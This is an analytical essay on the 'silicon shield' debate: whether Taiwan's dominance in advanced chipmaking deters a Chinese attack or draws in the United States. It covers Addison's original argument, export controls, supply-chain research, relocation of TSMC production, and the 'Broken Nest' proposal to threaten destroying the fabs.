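# The "silicon shield": whether Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack

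## What does the silicon shield claim, and where did the idea come from?

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's dependence on chips made in Taiwan protects the island from a Chinese attack. It assumes that China will hold back from a war that would stop the supply, and that the United States would fight to keep the supply going. The journalist Craig Addison put the phrase into print in 2000, when Taiwan mattered to the world's electronics industry mainly as a maker of computer hardware. Taiwanese politicians and executives took it up in earnest about twenty years later, when a single company on the island made nearly all of the world's most advanced chips.

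### A disputed island

Taiwan has had a separate government since 1949, when the Chinese Nationalist Party retreated there after losing a civil war to the Communists. It is now a democracy of about 23 million people, about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at its nearest point. The People's Republic of China has never ruled Taiwan but claims it as a province, and a 2005 Chinese law allows the use of "non-peaceful" means if Taiwan tries to secede. Those means could fall short of an invasion. In a blockade, China's military would stop sea and air traffic to and from the island. In a quarantine, China's coast guard or customs service would control the shipping and present this as law enforcement.

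The United States broke off official relations with Taiwan in 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which authorises arms sales to the island. Washington has mostly declined to say whether its own forces would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. This makes Chinese planning harder, but it also means everyone else has to guess what would sway an American president, and the silicon shield is one such guess.

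### Fabs, foundries and market shares

A fab is a factory that makes chips. Its machines build billions of electronic components on wafers of silicon, a process that takes three to four months and more than a thousand steps, according to a report in the Taipei Times (2022). Leading-edge chips, the processors made with the most advanced methods, also require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. AI chips then go through advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one finished unit.

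Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms design. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 with Taiwan's government as the major shareholder. He decided that TSMC would be a pure foundry, making chips for customers and never competing with them. Western companies that wanted to concentrate on design and cut costs sent it their orders, as Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm do today.

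Published figures for Taiwan's share of the world's chips range from a fifth to more than nine tenths, because they count different things. *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, by the Taiwanese scholar Roger Chifeng Liu, collects estimates that the US International Trade Commission made in 2023. The most recent official figures come from Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, whose *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (2026) gives numbers for advanced chips and for AI servers, the computers that house AI chips in data centres.

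| What the percentage measures | Taiwan's share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to make chips of every kind | about 21% | US International Trade Commission, 2023, in Liu |
| Logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) of every generation | over one third | US International Trade Commission, 2023, in Liu |
| Logic chips of the generations below 10 nanometres | about 92% | Industry report of 2021, in the Taipei Times; repeated by the Commission in 2023 |
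| "Advanced-node" chips, threshold not stated | over 90% | Lin, 2026 |
| AI servers | roughly 90% | Lin, 2026 |

The silicon shield argument relies on a dated estimate that Taiwan has 92 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for the most advanced chips. Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's lobby group published the estimate in April 2021, with South Korea holding the other 8 percent. Ten nanometres was a reasonable threshold for "most advanced" then, but TSMC was already starting trial production of 3-nanometre chips by the end of that year. Lin's figure suggests that Taiwan's share has stayed above 90 percent, though it comes from a minister making a case to a foreign audience. The narrator of *‘Silicon Shield’*, a podcast episode from the United States Institute of Peace, gave another common but mislabelled figure, saying that Taiwan makes 65 percent of the world's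 semiconductors. That is roughly Taiwan's share of contract chipmaking, which excludes chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves.

### Addison's argument

On 29 September 2000, the *International Herald Tribune* published a short comment article by Addison (2000), *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*. Addison had edited the trade magazine *Electronic Business Asia* in the mid-1990s and was about to publish a book. He noted that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan, and argued that an attack would cut off much of the world's supply. The damage would spread to IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco, which all relied on Taiwanese firms for manufacturing and components, and would wipe trillions of dollars off stock markets in the United States, Japan and Europe.

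Addison used this to argue for the first route, in which the shield deters China. Beijing would have to "think long and hard" before using force. Chinese officers might not understand what the loss of one Taiwanese fab would do to the world's computer supply, Addison wrote, but President Jiang Zemin must. Jiang had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics, and his son was a partner in a chip factory in Shanghai. But nearly all the losses listed in the article fall on American, Japanese and European companies, and Addison never explains there why those losses would restrain China if they didn't bring other countries into the war.

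Addison called American policy on Taiwan "intentionally vague" but judged that dependence on the island's hardware made intervention "highly probable". His model was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He thought the coalition cared more about the world's oil supply than about Kuwait itself, and that computer hardware would play the role of oil in Taiwan's case. Any American operation would need Japan's support, and Japan had its own reasons to give it because its chipmakers and laptop brands subcontracted much of their production to Taiwan.

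Addison cited the events of 1996 as evidence. China had test-fired missiles in the Taiwan Strait to frighten voters before the island's first free presidential election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier battle groups to the area. Addison interpreted the deployment as a warning against any action that might disrupt Taiwan's exports, as well as against an attack. The article gives no evidence that exports influenced the American decision.

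The book, *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*, followed in 2001. It was about Taiwan's computer industry rather than TSMC's chips. Jeremy Chiang, a Taiwanese researcher on foreign policy and technology who read the original manuscript, told USIP that it dealt with Taiwan as the "Republic of Computers", which mattered because of its market share and not because of any technological lead. By the early 2000s, Dell, Apple, Gateway and HP bought at least 95 percent of their notebook computers from Taiwanese manufacturers. But Taiwan did not yet have a lead in making the most difficult chips, which is much harder for other countries to copy than notebook assembly.

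### Deterrence by punishment

Theorists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, as mines, missiles and trained reserves do. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm, such as sanctions or retaliation, even if the attack succeeds. The silicon shield is a form of deterrence by punishment. Chip factories cannot physically stop an invasion, but China would lose the chips even if it took Taipei. American forces could well make an invasion fail, but on Addison's second route the chips only give the United States a reason to send them.

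According to a Taipei Times reviewer, Andy Grove, who built Intel into the world's leading chipmaker, called the prospect "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction". Mutually assured destruction is a Cold War term for the ability of the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy each other even after being struck first. The comparison fits how widely the harm would spread, but it is looser on another point, because nuclear retaliation required an order, whereas the loss of Taiwan's chips would follow from the fighting itself. In 2021 two American scholars proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs, which would add a deliberate threat of retaliation.

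### How Taiwan took up the idea

Addison turned the book into a documentary, *Silicon Shield: Two Chinas, One World*, which most accounts date to 2009. By then the argument had shifted towards China's own losses, with the two economies so entangled that an attack would be self-destructive. The film also hinted that the shield had kept the crisis of 1995 and 1996 from growing into an invasion. But Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president during the crisis, said in an interview for the film that Jiang was under pressure from the military to send Taiwan a message and never meant to attack. If so, there was no invasion for the shield to prevent. William Perry, the US secretary of defense at the time, was also interviewed and said that the shield raises the stakes but is not an absolute deterrent. The Taipei Times reviewer wrote that Addison had interviewed no Chinese decision-makers, and that China could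 attack Taiwan while sparing Hsinchu, the city where most of the fabs stood.

For some years afterwards the idea seemed to be fading. Early in 2019 Milo Hsieh argued in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom* that the shield had weakened because Taiwan had lost ground to China and South Korea, and once-prominent brands such as the phone maker HTC had faltered. TSMC's lead in advanced chips revived the idea, as did the chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic, which showed carmakers and governments how much they relied on a few factories. In February 2021 the Global Taiwan Institute's article *Taiwan Must Erect New Pillars of Deterrence* already listed the silicon shield as the newest pillar of the island's deterrence, and traced it to investment in Taiwan by global technology companies.

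A popular Chinese phrase helped revive the idea. People in Taiwan call TSMC the "divine mountain that guards the nation", which sounds like a statement about defence. Chang, who used a version of the phrase in a speech in April 2021, told the Taipei Times that the point was how hard it would be for Taiwan to create another company with TSMC's influence. In September 2021 the economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said that the chip industry appeared to be connected to national security, but her ministry later played down the silicon shield and preferred to say that Taiwan held "an important position in the global supply chain".

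In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy*, President Tsai Ing-wen (2021) called the semiconductor industry a "silicon shield" against "aggressive attempts by authoritarian regimes to disrupt global supply chains". Writers often cite the essay to show that Tsai believed in the silicon shield, but the sentence concerns economic coercion and does not mention invasion. When discussing the military threat, Tsai wrote about anti-ship missiles, reserve forces and coast guard cooperation. In a speech in late 2022, Tsai described dependence on Taiwan's chips as "not a risk" but the key to reorganising the global industry (Taipei Times, 2022).

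TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, came closer to Addison's original claim. In a CNN interview in August 2022, the week US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, Liu said that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause great economic turmoil on both sides. According to the Taipei Times, Liu concluded that TSMC's place in China's economy was a deterrent.

Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip industry protects it. Scott Huang, a researcher at the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, told the Daily Maverick (2025) that without semiconductors China would probably have attacked much earlier. The Asia Times has described this view as an updated theory, in which China holds back because its own economy needs the chips, and contrasted it with Addison's article, in which the United States steps in to protect its supplies. The contrast is nearly right,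 but in 2000 Addison also expected China to be deterred, by the harm an attack would do to other countries. The emphasis on China's own needs came later.

Addison's own account changed in the same way. In a 2021 interview with Cristina J. Orgaz for BBC News Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service, Addison used the shield to mean Taiwan's lead in advanced chips and stressed the damage a war would do to China itself. As a new reason for American intervention, Addison said that an invasion would give China the world's most advanced fabs, along with the weapons Washington had sold to Taipei. Addison said the proof that the shield worked was that China had not carried out its stated intention to take the island by force if necessary. Yet in the same interview Addison noted that most military experts thought China incapable of a full-scale attack. If China could not invade, it would not have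 attacked with or without the chips, so the long peace is weak evidence for the shield.

### Dissent, and a softer vocabulary

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from within Taiwan's own debate. Late in 2025 John Cheng, a retired businessman from Hong Kong, called the shield a "comforting illusion" in the Taipei Times and argued that Taiwan shields TSMC, rather than the reverse. Cheng granted that the chips had raised the cost of a war and made the world hesitate, but argued that if the United States fought, it would do so to stop the regional order from collapsing, not to save TSMC. Taiwan could also lose the shield, Cheng argued, because whoever controlled TSMC would control the world's dependence on it until Western governments cut off machines, software and chemicals and the captured fabs stopped.

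Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, wrote in the Taipei Times that the United States had wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945, decades before Taiwan made chips that anyone needed, and would still want to if Taiwan had the economy of Guam. Oeuillet also objected that talk of a silicon shield makes the Taiwanese look like blackmailers and their friends look like cynics. The history shows that American interest in Taiwan does not require chips, but chips could still add to it. Washington's break with Taipei in 1979 suggests that strategic location alone has not always secured the island full support. Roger Liu takes a middle position, treating the shield as a shifting mix of leverage and vulnerability rather than "a stable insurance policy", because the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan gives other countries a reason both to protect the island and to build fabs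 elsewhere.

In 2026 Taiwan's leaders mostly used language that Oeuillet might accept. President Lai Ching-te told the Computex trade fair in June that the most responsible thing Taiwan could do for global supply chains was to preserve the political status quo. To Iannone (2026), in *Taiwan’s ‘AI shield’ needs ASEAN*, this sounded like an admission that Taiwan and those supply chains depend on each other. Iannone wrote that AI servers alone were set to make up two fifths of Taiwan's exports and that the boom might leave the island more exposed. In September Lai credited the industry's strength to democracy and the rule of law and presented Taiwan as a partner that keeps its promises (*Taiwan’s chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says*, Taipei Times, 2026). Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu was blunter at Computex, saying "We use technology to connect with the world, not to control it,"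 according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026).

The old argument still underlies recent statements from Taiwan. On 15 October Lai said that the world would rely on Taiwan more and more as demand for AI grew, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026). Lin's 3 November article in *Foreign Affairs*, "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan", called the island an "indispensable" partner and not a competitor. This is Addison's second route, with AI in place of notebook computers and no mention of war. In Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), a US State Department spokesperson responded in commercial terms, calling Taiwan America's fourth-largest trading partner and welcoming TSMC's latest $100 billion for factories in the United States. When TSMC announced that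 investment in July, Taiwan's government promised to work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

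## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter China or commit the United States?

The claim that chips deter China has three premises: China needs chips made in Taiwan, an attack would cut them off, and the loss would be large enough to change its leaders' decision. China does need the chips today, but its need is declining. An invasion would probably cut them off. Specialists disagree mostly about whether the loss would change the leaders' decision. For chips to bring in the United States, Americans must depend on them, fighting must offer some hope of saving the supply, and a president must think saving it is worth a war with a nuclear power.

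### How much China needs the chips

China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, Denny Roy of the East-West Center wrote in Asia Times in 2025. Beijing has been trying to end its reliance on foreign chips for more than a decade. Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wrote in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023) that Beijing set a target in 2014 of meeting 70 percent of its chip demand with domestic production by 2025, and in 2019 added a target of 80 percent by 2030.

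China fell far behind these targets. Chinese firms made only 5.9 percent of the chips that China used in 2020, according to a US congressional commission quoted by Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours fewer military commitments abroad. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, published in 2023, David Sacks put self-sufficiency closer to 16 percent. The higher figure probably includes chips that foreign companies make in China. (This Sacks is a Taiwan specialist, not the Trump adviser of the same name.)

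More recent evidence suggests that China can replace a growing share of the chips it buys from Taiwan, but not the most advanced ones. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) reports that China has about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States 74 percent, though it notes that the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. Huawei's revenue from AI chips has grown rapidly, and China's current five-year plan prioritizes expanding domestic capacity over matching the best foreign hardware. But Chinese engineers still face serious problems with EUV lithography, and the paper cites assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030.

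On the second premise, an invasion would very likely stop production by damaging the fabs, causing engineers to flee or cutting off foreign supplies. Whether China could ever restart captured fabs is a separate dispute. The premise is weaker for a blockade or quarantine, because China would decide which ships could pass and could try to keep its own deliveries coming. Pham and Scholten concede that supply chains work best as a deterrent against a full-scale invasion.

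### Export controls and the size of the loss

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, argues that these controls weaken the deterrent because a war can't deprive China of chips it already can't buy. Tighter controls also push Chinese firms to find substitutes, which would reduce the shock if a war cut off the remaining supply. Even if substitution fails, McKinney sees a danger that Beijing might decide it can catch up in computing only by taking Taiwan's factories.

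The second danger resembles one described by the political scientist Dale Copeland, whose theory Pham and Scholten discuss. Copeland holds that trade restrains leaders only while they expect it to continue, and that a country that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them has a reason to fight sooner.

Pottinger wants more export controls to help deter China, mainly on the components that Chinese firms need to build their own chipmaking machines rather than on ordinary chips. Naura, China's largest maker of such equipment, has bought parts from American, European and Japanese suppliers. If the allies withheld these parts, China would have to keep importing chips for longer, and its leaders might be less confident of withstanding the supply shock that would follow an attack on Taiwan.

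McKinney and Pottinger are partly talking about different controls. Banning chip sales to China removes something it could lose in a war, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment keeps it dependent on imported chips. Washington has used both. But equipment bans also give China a reason to develop its own machines, and Pottinger accepts that export controls tend to delay a rival rather than stop it. The choice depends on when a war is most likely. Pham and Scholten, who side with McKinney, admit that anyone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer the controls.

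American policy has not consistently followed either argument. The Trump administration lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, case by case in January 2026. It has since cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies. TSMC makes the H200, so these sales restore a little of the Chinese dependence on Taiwan that earlier controls removed.

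### Unification against economic loss

Sacks grants that Taiwan's chips act as a "brake" by raising the cost of force. But they don't reduce China's desire for the island, and he thinks China's leaders care more about keeping unification possible than about the economy. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would "almost certainly attack regardless of the economic fallout".

Roy reaches a similar view from China's past behaviour. In the early 1980s many observers expected Beijing to leave Hong Kong under British administration because the colony made money for China. Beijing took it back in 1997 and began dismantling its civil liberties in 2020, at some risk to its economy. In 1989 the government accepted sanctions and damage to its reputation to crush the Tiananmen protests. These cases show that the Communist Party will accept harm for the sake of political control, but the harm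 was far smaller than a war over Taiwan would cause. Britain handed Hong Kong over by treaty, and the sanctions after Tiananmen did not close China's export markets for long.

McKinney thinks critics who point to the age of China's claim misunderstand deterrence. China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, but has not invaded because it has expected to lose more than it would gain. Chips are now part of that expected loss. This is a good answer to the claim that chips are irrelevant, but it does not show that they are decisive, and McKinney describes the effect as marginal. A marginal effect could matter if Chinese leaders were undecided about a war of choice. It would matter much less if they believed they were about to lose Taiwan for good, which is when Roy and Sacks expect an attack.

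Chips can also add to the benefits of an attack. In June 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize TSMC to secure its industry. According to Defense Priorities, Chen was discussing a scenario in which the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. McKinney cites Chen as evidence that influential people in China include TSMC in their calculations. *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) raises the possibility that China could also take Taiwan to erase America's lead in AI. To do so, China would only need to deny the fabs to the United States, not run them.

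### What conquest cannot capture

Research on whether trade prevents war has produced conflicting results. Most studies count exports and imports of finished goods, according to *how economic interdependence shapes international security* from IGCC, a University of California research institute. In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026), Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten instead study global value chains, in which parts and materials cross several borders before the finished product is sold. They argue that this trade should deter escalation far more than ordinary trade does, because an invader can capture a factory but not its foreign suppliers.

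The evidence comes from a qualitative comparative analysis of all international crises and whether each one escalated. In this method, the researcher records each case's conditions, such as heavy value-chain trade or a large gap in military power, then groups cases with the same combination and calculates the share that had the outcome. If eight of ten crises with the same combination did not escalate, that combination would have a consistency of 0.8. Finally, the researcher removes conditions that make no difference. If crises with conditions A and B stay contained both with and without C, then C is dropped. The method suits questions in which causes work together, whereas a standard regression usually estimates the separate effect of each factor.

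Pham and Scholten found that value chains on the whole promote peace, and concluded that bringing production home can unintentionally undermine it. The finding covers only disputes that had already become crises, so it provides little evidence of how often trade keeps a dispute from becoming one. Countries that share complex supply chains may also differ in other ways that keep them from fighting, such as wealth or common allies, and a comparison of past crises cannot fully separate these influences. No past crisis has involved a bottleneck as narrow as EUV lithography, so applying the pattern to Taiwan requires further extrapolation.

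In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten explain that TSMC cannot make its best chips without ASML's machines, which need German lasers and optics. TSMC also needs Japanese chemicals and design software that is mostly American. Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They argue that TSMC's factories would be a reason to invade if the factories could run on Taiwanese inputs alone. But China could not seize and use them as Japan did the oil fields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War.

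This is a strong argument against invading Taiwan for its chips, but a weaker one against invading for unification, which is China's main reason for wanting the island. That reason would remain even if China could not use the chip plants. The threat to withhold EUV machines also adds little, since China already cannot buy them.

### Would the United States fight for chips?

The United States clearly depends on Taiwan's chips. Sacks wrote that companies from Apple to General Motors would struggle to produce anything after an attack, and that replacing Taiwan's capacity would take years. This dependence gives the United States a reason to prevent a war, but not necessarily to join one, because once the fighting had started, American intervention might save Taiwan but not the fabs.

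Addison's model for American intervention was the Gulf War of 1991, which the United States fought without a treaty obligation to defend Kuwait. The war supports the idea that the United States will fight over a vital resource, though Washington also wanted to protect Saudi Arabia and reverse Iraq's annexation of Kuwait. But the world's dependence on Gulf oil had not deterred Iraq, which wanted Kuwait's oil for itself. Unlike China, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Oil production also recovers from war more easily than chipmaking would. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti wells, and crews had put out the last fires by November 1991.

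Dependence on Confederate cotton did not bring Britain or France into the American Civil War. In 1861 the Confederacy produced roughly three quarters of the world's cotton, according to Ketagalan Media (2026), and its leaders held back exports to force the two countries to intervene. The shortage caused mass unemployment in Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton industry. But manufacturers had built up stocks, and Egypt and India gradually supplied more, at a higher cost. Once Abraham Lincoln had made the war a fight against slavery, helping the Confederacy became politically untenable in Europe. For Britain, intervening would also have meant war with the Union.

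Meng Kit Tang, who compares Taiwan's chips to the Confederacy's cotton in Ketagalan Media, points out that chips are much harder to replace and that Taiwan is not withholding them. Taiwan also has a better political case in Washington than the Confederacy had in London. These differences make American intervention more likely than British intervention was. Still, Britain put up with severe economic pain to avoid war with a strong opponent, and the United States would face a far more dangerous opponent.

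Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that the United States should stay out of a war over Taiwan. Writing on 10 November, he welcomed TSMC's plan to spend about a quarter of a trillion dollars on ten American plants, but warned that the investment could help drag the country into a war and might come to look like a "large bribe" to secure American protection. In his view, guarding TSMC's factories in Taiwan cannot justify fighting China, a highly motivated nuclear power, close to its own shores over interests that are secondary for most Americans. Defense Priorities made a related argument around 2022, that a war between the United States and China would cost far more than any loss of chips.

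The comparison of costs is hard to dispute if only chips are at stake, but supporters of defending Taiwan usually also cite other reasons, such as Japan's security and the credibility of American alliances. Goldstein's conclusion is also about what the United States ought to do. The warning about being dragged in makes sense only if economic ties could influence Washington. If Chinese leaders think they could, they have some reason for caution, whether or not Goldstein is right about American interests.

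Roy doubts that the current White House can be counted on. Earlier administrations saw Taiwan as important to American leadership in Asia, and chips added to that strategic interest. President Trump has instead accused Taiwan of stealing America's chip business and stressed how easily China could bombard the island. Roy argues that without the strategic interest, the chip supply becomes an isolated problem that Washington might solve in other ways. In August 2023, according to Roy, the Republican presidential candidate Vivek Ramaswamy proposed one such way, which was to abandon Taiwan once the United States no longer needed its chips.

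### Moving production to America

Many people in Taiwan therefore see moving chipmaking abroad as a threat to their security. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Taiwan should move half its chipmaking capacity to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that its negotiators had never agreed to a 50–50 split and would not.

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement without such a split. Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Companies that build enough in the United States can avoid certain tariffs. In July, TSMC raised its planned American spending to $265 billion, Voice of America reported.

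The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. In February Taiwan called it "impossible" to move 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States. But the American target could be met with less than 40 percent of Taiwan's capacity, because Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world.

Taiwan's main parties both oppose giving up half of the industry, but they disagree about the investments already under way. Politicians from the opposition Kuomintang have joked that TSMC will become "USMC", and former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling the company as a "protection fee". Chinese state media repeat such criticism to persuade the Taiwanese that America is exploiting them. Modern Diplomacy's *The 'Silicon Drain'* (2025) warns that if the Taiwanese come to believe this, their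 will to resist Chinese pressure could collapse. That would harm Taiwan's defence even if the fabs stayed in Taiwan.

The Stimson Center replies that cooperation could strengthen the shield. It argues that as American and Taiwanese companies develop AI chips together, their interests become harder to separate, and that the United States will need Taiwan for most of its supply while the new plants grow. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but that underinvestment in the island's defences would be concerning (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

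Pham and Scholten try to distinguish helpful relocation from harmful relocation. They argue that a TSMC plant in Arizona gives the United States some insurance and leaves the wider network in place, whereas copying the whole supply chain at home would make the country less willing to defend Taiwan. The reply about closer ties is therefore most convincing while the American plants only supplement Taiwan's. The United States would still control the factories in Arizona if Taiwan fell, so investment there creates goodwill and business links but doesn't give it the same stake in Taiwan as dependence on chips made on the island. Relocation changes China's incentives less, because China could not expect to buy chips from Arizona during a war over Taiwan.

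### Why the long peace proves little

China has not invaded Taiwan in more than 75 years, and for most of that time the island did not lead the world in chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick treat the prospect of American military intervention as central. That prospect and China's long inability to invade could explain the peace over the whole period, even without the chip industry.

Twenty-five years without an attack is only weak evidence that the shield works. If the chance of an attack were 2 percent a year without the shield and 1 percent with it, the chance of 25 years without an attack would be about 60 percent without the shield (0.98 to the 25th power) and 78 percent with it. Someone who was 50 percent confident at the start that the shield works should be only about 56 percent confident after those 25 years. These numbers are invented, but the evidence is weak whenever attacks would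 be rare with or without the shield.

Better evidence would come from records of Chinese leaders' deliberations, or from comparing situations that differ only in their dependence on chips. Keenan Harris attempted the second in the doctoral dissertation *Taiwanese Silicon Shield* (2026) by adding changes in the chip supply chain to SIGNAL, an existing wargame about nuclear escalation. In a preliminary analysis, the shield delayed the breakdown of deterrence but made it more likely in later rounds, as players felt pressure to secure the chips or deny them to others. The result is a reason to take the danger seriously, but not an estimate of what Beijing would do, because players do not face a real war or the loss of power at home.

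## Would threatening to destroy the chip factories deter an invasion?

The threat could deter an invasion only if Chinese leaders thought they could use captured chip factories, believed Taiwan would destroy the factories first, and were undecided enough about invading for the loss to matter. McKinney and Harris proposed the threat in *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College.

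### Punishment without an American war

McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. The United States could regain its old military advantage only through an arms race that it could not easily win. A threat to strike the Chinese mainland would risk nuclear war, so Beijing has good reason to doubt that an American president would carry it out.

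The 14-hour figure comes from one unnamed person, and other specialists are less pessimistic. In *Broken Nest*, a War College podcast about the article, Roger Cliff (2022) said his 2015 analysis had found that China could not conquer Taiwan in the near term. He also thought the United States could keep its ability to defeat an invasion without an all-out arms race.

McKinney and Harris want penalties that China would suffer even if it conquered Taiwan, and that would not require Americans to fight. The name "Broken Nest" comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. They aim to make Taiwan unwantable again, as it was in 1975, when Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would refuse the island if the United States handed it over then because it was "not wantable".

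They argue that the best way to do this is to threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities. Losing TSMC's chips would stall China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war, and the shortage would last for years afterwards. That would hurt a ruling party whose legitimacy depends on growth and stability. To convince Beijing that the threat is real, they suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was certain. The United States and its allies would also announce plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and give them refuge. In a December 2021 interview, McKinney said that factories can eventually be rebuilt, but that skilled people are the key to doing so.

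Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its own iron-ore mines if Germany invaded. Germany never did, but it bought Swedish ore for most of the war, so it had little need to seize the mines. Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau add in *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* (The National Interest, 2022) that Germany wanted Sweden for its ore, whereas China's claim to Taiwan is also ideological and historical.

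The threat to destroy the fabs is only one part of McKinney and Harris's proposal. They also call for better defensive weapons, preparations for guerrilla resistance, sanctions, and a warning that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons after an invasion. They write that none of these punishments would be enough alone.

The other half of the article, which accounts of it often leave out, proposes ways to make peace more acceptable to Beijing. McKinney and Harris think China is more likely to attack if it believes it is permanently losing Taiwan. They want Washington to say plainly that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that the United States has no plans to support independent statehood, while still opposing any use of force. Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that the United States already gives these reassurances, and that polls show most Taiwanese prefer to keep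 the island's ambiguous status. Cliff, who summarised Chan's critique, agreed that the reassurances would add nothing new.

### When the fabs are a prize

The broken nest proposal is based on the worry that working fabs could tempt an invader, whereas the silicon shield theory holds that they keep Taiwan safe. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in the first Trump administration, warned that control of TSMC's plants would make China "like the new OPEC of silicon chips", according to Semafor's *The US would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades*. McKinney quotes a popular Chinese columnist, Chen Feng, who called Taiwan's chip industry a potential "springboard" for China's economy.

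McKinney says the idea also came from Liu Cixin's Chinese science fiction series *Three-Body Problem*. In the story, humanity holds off alien invaders by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to the rest of the universe, which would get both destroyed. The threat works only if the invaders believe humans would carry it out.

An invented example shows how destroying the fabs could change Beijing's decision. Suppose that for China's leaders, unification is worth 100, captured fabs are worth 20, the losses from a war equal 90, and peace is worth 0. Invasion then yields 100 + 20 − 90 = +30, so they attack. If Taiwan would destroy the fabs, China would not gain the 20 and would also suffer a chip shortage, a loss of 15. Invasion would then yield 100 − 90 − 15 = −5, so they would not attack.

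| Case | Invasion if Taiwan leaves the fabs intact | Invasion if Taiwan destroys them | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unification worth 100, fabs usable | +30 | −5 | Prevents the invasion |
| Unification worth 150, fabs usable | +80 | +45 | None: China invades anyway |
| Unification worth 100, fabs useless to China | −5 | −5 | None: China holds back anyway |

In the last case China could not run the fabs, so it would lose the chips whatever Taiwan did. If China could run them, then with these numbers the threat changes China's decision only if unification is worth between 70 and 105. Below that range China would not attack even without the threat, and above it China would attack anyway and accept the loss of the chips.

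The example also shows why reassurance matters. If Chinese leaders came to believe that waiting meant losing Taiwan for good, they might value peace at −10 instead of 0. They would then prefer an invasion worth −5, even with the fabs destroyed.

Cliff doubts that anyone can quantify what unification is worth to China. China already trades with Taiwan and invests there, so he considers the gain from unification almost entirely symbolic. A Chinese leader might accept nearly any material loss to achieve it, especially if he could lose power for losing Taiwan.

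### Would Taiwan carry out the threat?

Once Chinese troops had landed, deterrence would already have failed. Destroying the factories then would wreck Taiwan's most important industry without undoing the invasion. Taiwan would need TSMC to pay for rebuilding if it won, and its people would be poorer under occupation if it lost. Beijing can see this too, and might expect Taiwan's leaders not to carry out the threat.

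In the example, carrying out the threat lowers the value of invasion by 35. If Beijing thinks Taiwan will do so with probability *p*, the expected value of invasion is 30 − 35*p*, which is below zero only when *p* is above about 86 percent. A threat that Beijing only half believes would therefore not deter an invasion.

An automatic trigger would make the threat more credible by taking the choice away from frightened leaders, but only if Beijing believed that nobody in Taipei could switch it off. The trigger could also go off by mistake, and it would destroy the fabs even in a war that Taiwan was about to win. McKinney and Harris worry less about this because they expect China to win, but the risk is greater if Cliff is right about the military balance.

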